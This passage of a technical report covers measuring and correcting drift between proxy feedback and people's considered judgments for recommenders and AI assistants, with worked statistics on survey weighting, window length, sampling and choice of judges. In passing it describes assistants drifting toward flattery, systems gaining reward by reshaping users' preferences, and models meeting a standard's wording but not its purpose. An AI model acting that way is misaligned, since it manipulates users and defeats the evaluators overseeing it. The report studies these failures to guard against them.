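*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company behind a large commercial recommender system asked users to rate items they had recently consumed. The company trained a model to predict these ratings for other users and items, then used both predicted ratings and predicted engagement to rank its recommendations. The researchers found that groups with higher response rates also gave higher ratings, so a model trained on the raw answers would learn mostly from satisfied people.

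To address this, they trained one neural network to predict both a user's rating and the probability that the user would answer the survey. During training, they weighted each answer by one divided by that probability, so answers from people unlikely to respond counted for more. This reduced the prediction error for groups that seldom answered without increasing it for the others. In live tests, ranking by the corrected predictions increased user satisfaction.

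Suppose a company surveys 5,000 frequent users, of whom 80% are satisfied, and 5,000 occasional users, of whom 40% are satisfied. Overall satisfaction is 60%. If 8% of the frequent users (400 people) and 2% of the occasional users (100 people) answer, 72% of the answers will be favourable. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate, 12.5 for frequent users and 50 for occasional users, brings the estimate back to 60%. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise because a few answers now count heavily, so the 500 weighted answers are about as informative as 320 from a random sample.

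Weighting fails when people's willingness to answer depends on their satisfaction in ways that the company's records don't show. Suppose that 60% of users are satisfied, that 6% of satisfied users answer but only 3% of dissatisfied ones do, and that the two groups look the same in the records. Then 75% of the answers will be favourable. Weighting would treat every answer equally, so the estimate would stay at 75%, which is 15 points too high. A correction term based on these answers would add the same 15-point error to the company's estimate from clicks.

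*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, a later paper by Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2022), uses surveys directly in training. One neural network predicts how satisfied a user was with each item they consumed. Another learns which items to recommend, and its reward includes those predictions. The two networks are trained together, and the paper reports promising results from live experiments. If new survey answers keep arriving, they correct the first network's predictions as the recommendations change. However, users may spend only a few seconds on a rating in a feed, so it may not be a considered judgment.

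The estimated response rates can also become outdated. For example, users who come to like an assistant's flattery may start answering more of its surveys. The company can re-estimate the rates without collecting new judgments, because it can see who answered and who didn't. It is harder to reach people who never receive the survey. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments over-represent very active users and can miss anyone who doesn't visit during the test. If flattery has driven some users away, their chance of answering a survey inside the product is zero, and no weighting of the remaining answers can recover their views.

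## When to collect fresh judgments, on which outputs and from whom

Fresh judgments usually arrive a few at a time, so a developer has to decide how many weeks of them to use when estimating the correction term (the average gap between people's judgments and the proxy mapping's predictions). Using more weeks reduces random error, but the oldest judgments reflect a gap that has since changed.

### How many weeks to average

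The following calculation is this report's own. Suppose the gap drifts steadily by d a week, r judgments arrive each week, and individual gaps have a standard deviation of σ. If the developer averages the last w weeks, the average judgment is w/2 weeks old, so the estimate lags behind the true gap by dw/2. Its variance is σ²/(rw), which makes its expected squared error

(dw/2)² + σ²/(rw)

This is smallest when

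w³ = 2σ²/(rd²)

For example, if the gap drifts by one percentage point a week (d = 0.01), with 100 judgments a week and σ = 0.5, the best window is 3.7 weeks.

| Weeks averaged | Error from lag | Random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 3.7 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.032 |
| 8 | 0.040 | 0.018 | 0.044 |
| 26 | 0.130 | 0.010 | 0.130 |

The half-year average is the worst of the four, but it would look the most precise because the usual standard error measures only random error. A developer would report a standard error of one percentage point for an estimate that is off by thirteen points.

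Collecting four times as many judgments shortens the best window to 2.3 weeks and cuts the error from 0.032 only to 0.020. Without drift, four times the judgments would halve the error. With drift, the error at the best window is

(√3/2) · (2σ²d/r)^(1/3)

so it falls only with the cube root of the number of judgments. The formula depends on d and r only through their ratio, which means that slowing the drift to a quarter of its speed helps as much as collecting four times the judgments. If training causes most of the drift, a developer who can't afford more judgments can get the same benefit by updating the model more slowly.

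A developer could also fit a straight line to the judgments and read off its latest value. If the drift were steady for 26 weeks, this would reduce the error to 0.020 with the original 100 judgments a week. But few kinds of drift are that steady. Google's users learned quickly at first and then more slowly until their learning levelled off, and a new model can change the gap suddenly, so a line fitted to the past half year could easily slope the wrong way.

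### Releases, calendars and alarms

After a release, judgments of the old version bias the average for as long as they stay in it, so it makes sense to collect more judgments at that point and give less weight to the older ones. A developer who can collect 1,300 judgments a quarter and releases one major version in that time could collect 400 in the first week and 75 in each of the other twelve. The average of the first week's judgments would have a standard error of 0.025, compared with 0.05 if the developer collected 100 every week. Early judgments are also more useful because the developer can still adjust training. In the experiments with refreshed reward models, policies that over-optimised early did not recover when training continued from them.

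A company that releases a version every five hours, as Cursor has, can't collect a new batch of judgments for each one. It could instead track how far the policy has moved from the last version people judged, and ask for extra judgments once that distance passes a limit.

The distance between policies is an incomplete guide to when to collect fresh judgments, though. In the flattery example, the policy became much more flattering while moving only a short distance. Distance also doesn't measure outside drift or changes in how users react. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm assistants became less appealing although the models never changed. A developer therefore needs some fresh judgments every week, even when the model has not changed.

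An automatic drift detector may make it less work to decide when to ask people again, but its alarms may be unreliable. Most detectors compare a recent window of data with an earlier one and raise an alarm if the two differ enough. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that whether a detector raises an alarm depends on where the windows begin and end. Detectors react faster with short windows and are more stable with long ones, and in practice nobody can verify whether an alarm corresponds to a real change.

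Gower-Winter and colleagues compared methods on 11 streams of data, including weather records and keystrokes. Two random forests that retrained at fixed intervals, without a detector, were competitive with the best methods that could update after every case. When the two leading adaptive methods had to update at the same intervals, one of the two forests had the highest accuracy on every stream. The forest that kept all its old data beat the one that kept only recent data on eight of the 11. The researchers also note that detectors which raise more alarms tend to do better, up to a point, and suggest that this is because more alarms lead to more frequent retraining. Labels in these streams cost nothing, so the results don't show how to spend a limited budget of human judgments, but they give a developer little reason to prefer a detector's alarms to a fixed schedule.

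Repeated checks also produce false alarms. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), a detector at its default threshold raised a false alarm in 8% to 68% of runs on data without drift, depending on its settings. Each run had at least hundreds of checks, but a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate still has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent. An alarm can be a good reason to collect the next batch of judgments early. Without an alarm, the batch is still worth collecting on schedule, because a detector that monitors only outputs and clicks can't detect changes in what people think on reflection.

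### Which outputs to judge

Part of every batch should be a random sample of the current policy's outputs, since nobody can list in advance all the ways a model might go wrong. Two kinds of output should also be sampled more often than they occur. The first is outputs that are much more probable under the new policy than under the old one, because the old judgments cover few of them. The second is outputs with extremely high proxy scores, because training will make them more common and because they include the ones the mapping overrates most.

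Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers in a week, and 500 of them fall into one of these groups. A random sample of 200 would include only about ten of those 500. The developer could instead collect judgments on 100 of the 500 and 100 of the other 9,500. If people endorse 30 of the first hundred and 70 of the second, the raw average is 50%, which is far too low for the assistant as a whole. Using the same weighting as for survey answers, the developer counts each judgment from the small group as 5 answers and each of the others as 95. The weighted average is (30 × 5 + 70 × 95)/10,000 = 68%.

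Judging more of the suspicious answers makes the overall estimate less precise. Its standard error is about 0.044, compared with 0.033 for 200 judgments chosen at random. But the standard error for the 500 suspicious answers falls from about 0.14 to 0.05. A developer who is about to train on the mapping will usually want more precision on the suspicious answers, while one who only wants to report overall approval will want a more precise overall estimate.

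### How far old and partial judgments can help

Companies can easily end up judging only outputs that already did well, for example by reviewing only the edits that programmers kept. Lenders have the same problem, known as *selective labels*, because they can find out whether someone repays only if that person receives a loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining on such data can make a model as wrong as its range allows, even if nobody's behaviour changes.

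The proof uses a lender with two groups of applicants, one with 90% of the people and one with 10%. Everyone would repay. The lender's crude model has a single number for how much more reliable the small group is than the large one. If the lender could see everyone's repayments, the best value would be zero, because any higher value underrates the large group. But any positive value makes the lender reject the large group. The lender then sees only the small group's perfect record, and retraining raises the number to its maximum.

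Valdrighi and colleagues propose training against a worst case for the missing labels. This requires an upper and a lower limit on the chance of a good outcome in each unlabelled case, and labels collected under earlier models can supply those limits. In terms of an assistant, the endorsement rate for an unjudged kind of output must lie within

old endorsement rate ± (Lₓ · difference between the outputs + L_θ · difference between the models)

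Lₓ limits how fast endorsement can change from one output to a slightly different one, and L_θ limits how fast it can change as the model changes. Suppose people endorsed 70% of a certain kind of answer from an old version, and L_θ is 0.05. If the current model is two units away from that version, between 60% and 80% of the same kind of answer must now deserve endorsement. At six units, the range is 40% to 100%. At fourteen, it is 0% to 100%, so the old judgments no longer narrow it.

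This gives a developer a principled reason to keep old judgments but trust them less as the model changes. But the limits fail if users tire of an unchanged model or if a news event changes their minds, because the formula has no term for time.

In simulations of a lender with 100,000 applicants a round, the limits for rejected applicants narrowed to an average width of 0.08 over 400 rounds. Of the methods tested, the one using these limits came closest to the stable model the lender would have reached with every label. Pooling labels from the latest three rounds barely improved on using the newest alone, because all three lacked the same sort of people. Weighting each label by its chance of being observed did worst and diverged, because rejected applicants' labels have no chance of being observed.

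The remedy depends on knowing Lₓ and L_θ, neither of which a developer can learn from selected labels alone. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a random sample also helps here. When their simulated lender accepted 2,000 applicants at random, it estimated Lₓ at 0.287, although the true value was 0.15. The limits were therefore wider than necessary, but the final model's loss rose by only 0.001. Applying this to an assistant would be harder, because the lender described people by a credit score and a group, while nobody has an agreed measure of how far apart two conversations are.

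### Finding causes by varying the system

Even a complete set of judgments may not show why people judged the answers as they did. Suppose an assistant always uses a warm tone for personal questions and a plain tone for factual ones, and people endorse 60% of the personal answers and 80% of the factual ones. The warm tone may have put people off, or personal questions may be harder to answer well. More judgments of answers produced this way can't show which explanation is right, because the tone always changes with the topic.

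*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves a general version of this for performative predictions, such as a credit rating that affects whether someone can repay. If a model always makes the same prediction for the same case, its data alone can't separate the prediction's influence on the outcome from the case's. Suppose the outcome is a·x + b·p, where x describes the case and p is the prediction. If the model always predicts p = c·x, the data determine only the sum a + bc. Many pairs of a and b fit equally well, and they imply different outcomes under a new model.

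Ignoring the influence altogether causes an error that grows quickly. Under squared loss, moving from an old model to a new one adds

b² · (average squared difference between the two models' predictions)

With b = 0.5 and a typical difference of 0.2, the extra loss is 0.01. Doubling the difference makes it 0.04.

A little randomness in the assistant's answers solves the problem. If the assistant gave plain answers to a random 5% of personal questions and people endorsed 75% of those answers, the developer would know that the warm tone was lowering endorsement by about 15 points. In simulations with 200,000 cases, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that even slight noise in the old model's predictions let them recover the true relation. Without any noise, including the predictions in the analysis made its forecasts worse. Even with randomness, the data can support conclusions only about models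 whose outputs the old one sometimes produced. They also describe ways to separate the effect of the case from the effect of the prediction without randomness, but these require stronger assumptions, such as that the two effects add up.

They advise recording the deployed model's predictions and updating it gradually. For an assistant, the record should include the version that wrote each answer, the probability it gave that answer and the score the proxy mapping gave the answer. Language models already choose their words partly at random, so developers who keep this record have some variation to work with. That variation helps explain reactions to individual answers, but not habits that people learn over months of using one version. To explain those habits, a developer has to vary people's earlier experience, for example through daily re-randomisation.

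A developer also needs enough cases to notice an effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning one of two predictions at random, before anyone trains or deploys a model, and comparing the outcomes. If a good outcome follows with probability p₀ in one group and p₁ in the other, they estimate that each group needs

N = 3.841 · (2s − s²) / (2(p₀ − p₁)²), where s = p₀ + p₁

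cases for a test at the 5% level. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 190 cases in each group, telling 50% from 55% takes about 770, and telling 50% from 52% takes about 4,800. These figures are optimistic. At that size, the expected result only just reaches the threshold, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes roughly twice as many cases.

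Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "region of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the available budget. With 200 considered judgments per group, most plausible effects of a small change in tone would be in that region. The test also assumes that the effect is the same for everyone. If warmth raised approval by ten points among half the users and lowered it by ten among the other half, the average outcomes would match and the test would detect no effect.

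The checkerboard method of Gower-Winter and colleagues, which swaps the labels given to groups of cases, works best before the model has settled, because the data stop changing once it has. In their simulations, a standard detector that looks for rising error missed performative drift every time, since the feedback had made the predictions more accurate. The checkerboard method failed on credit-card records of which only 0.17% were fraudulent. A company worried about harm to a small group of users should therefore sample that group separately.

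### Who should judge

Random sampling and careful timing can make judgments representative of what users think now. They can't correct for changes the system has made to users' standards, because fresh judgments reflect those changes too. A developer can compare current users' judgments with those of other judges, but each alternative has drawbacks.

| Judges | What they add | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
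| Current users, asked now | They know what they wanted and why | The system may have changed their standards |
| People who have not used the system | The system has not directly shaped their standards | They are hard to find or keep, and don't know the user's situation |
| Current users, asked weeks later | They can report regrets and hidden faults | Their verdicts arrive late, and some people never reply |
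| Reviewers with a fixed written standard | They apply the same criteria to every version | The criteria can be wrong or out of date |

Medical researchers sometimes keep a hold-out group, whose care doesn't depend on a model's predictions. Fybish and Susnjak describe such groups as a source of unbiased data for retraining, but acknowledge that they are hard to arrange in some medical settings. An assistant's developer could delay access for a random group and later ask its members to judge the same outputs as regular users. Random assignment matters because people who choose to avoid assistants probably differ from those who use them.

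A group of judges who don't use the assistant would be expensive to maintain, and its members may use a rival assistant or pick up new standards from friends and colleagues who use this one. Someone reading a stranger's conversation about a quarrel can see that the assistant was flattering, but can't tell whether the stranger followed the advice or how it turned out. A person who has learned statistics from an assistant may also be a better judge of its statistics than someone who hasn't.

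A developer can measure standard change by asking people to judge a frozen set of old outputs again every few months. Suppose regular users endorse 60% of the set in January and 72% in July, while endorsement in the hold-out group rises from 60% to 64%. The hold-out group's four-point rise reflects outside drift, and the other eight points of the regular users' rise are the estimated effect of using the assistant. But with 200 independent judgments from each group on each occasion, that estimate would have a standard error of nearly seven points. Reducing it to two points would take about 2,000 judgments per group on each occasion, so small changes take many judgments to detect.

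Asking users again after some weeks reveals faults that take time to appear, such as a bug in code or bad advice about a relationship. The averaging formula shows the cost of waiting. If every judgment arrives L weeks late, the squared error becomes

(d(L + w/2))² + σ²/(rw)

In the earlier example, a four-week delay shortens the best window to 2.2 weeks and raises the error from 0.032 to 0.061. No number of judgments can bring the error below 0.04, because the gap drifts that far while the developer waits. To reduce this error, the developer can also collect immediate judgments and use the delayed ones to correct them, but the immediate judgments then become another proxy, and their measured relation to the delayed ones can become outdated.

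Collecting judgments later doesn't remove the system's influence on users' standards either. Users who have adopted a distorted belief from an assistant may still defend its answer weeks later. If they have kept using the assistant, their judgment reflects even more exposure to it.

A fixed written standard doesn't change with users. It might require, for example, that an answer correct any factual mistake on which the user's plan depends. Reviewers can apply it to every version, and the developer can have them re-judge the frozen set to check that their interpretation hasn't shifted. But the people who write the standard decide what counts as good, and their mistakes persist until someone revises it. If training rewards compliance, the model may learn to satisfy the standard's wording without serving its purpose.

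### Which version of a person should count

Who judges the outputs partly determines whether the system will serve the preferences people had before using it or the ones they have now. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the choice between earlier and current preferences, using a model in which a person's way of evaluating things can change, including through the AI system's actions.

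In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would rather never see them, but if the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Judged by Bob's preferences at the time, the first exposure is worth −100 and each later one is worth +100. The table gives the value of showing him conspiracy theories five times in a row, with inaction counted as zero.

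| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Value of five exposures | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | 300 | Show them |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | −500 | Do nothing |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | 500 | Show them |

These objectives roughly match the kinds of judge. Asking current users now resembles real-time reward, and asking them much later resembles final reward. A standard written before the system's release is closer to initial reward. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time implicitly pursue real-time reward, while learning a reward model once and then optimising it can amount to pursuing initial reward. By the same reasoning, a developer who keeps updating the mapping with current users' judgments moves from initial towards real-time reward. The mapping stays accurate,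 but over a long enough horizon the system can earn more reward by making users easier to please.

Initial reward has the opposite fault, which is the main reason to honour changed preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, a system that follows his initial preferences will keep showing him conspiracies, even if he would otherwise lose interest. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may keep encouraging those patterns even though he would otherwise have come to question them. If someone asks an assistant to refuse all her requests for junk food and later changes her mind, her new preference also deserves to be taken seriously, because she still has the right to decide how she lives.

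We can't use the mathematics to decide between these cases. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story about Bob, with the same numbers, can make the influence seem desirable. For instance, an assistant might introduce a reluctant reader to difficult novels that he comes to love.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. They find that each one either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many situations the only acceptable action is to do nothing. Optimising over a shorter period helps with some kinds of influence but can introduce others. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose wishes are changing, even without a theory of which of those wishes count.

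A developer could partly adopt the cautious objectives. If regular users, hold-out judges and reviewers all endorse a kind of answer, the developer can reward it with some confidence. If only regular users endorse it, the developer can leave it out of the reward until someone finds out why. This would exclude some real improvements, including ones that only experienced users can recognise, so it is better for guarding against flattery or emotional attachment than for judging technical skill.

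It may also help to give users more information before they judge. A developer could show people their own verdicts from a year earlier, explain how the assistant has changed since, and ask whether they are glad to have changed their minds. Someone who has since learned statistics could explain why their old verdict was wrong. Some people who had merely grown used to flattery might reconsider, although a convinced conspiracy theorist would probably also be glad to have changed their mind.
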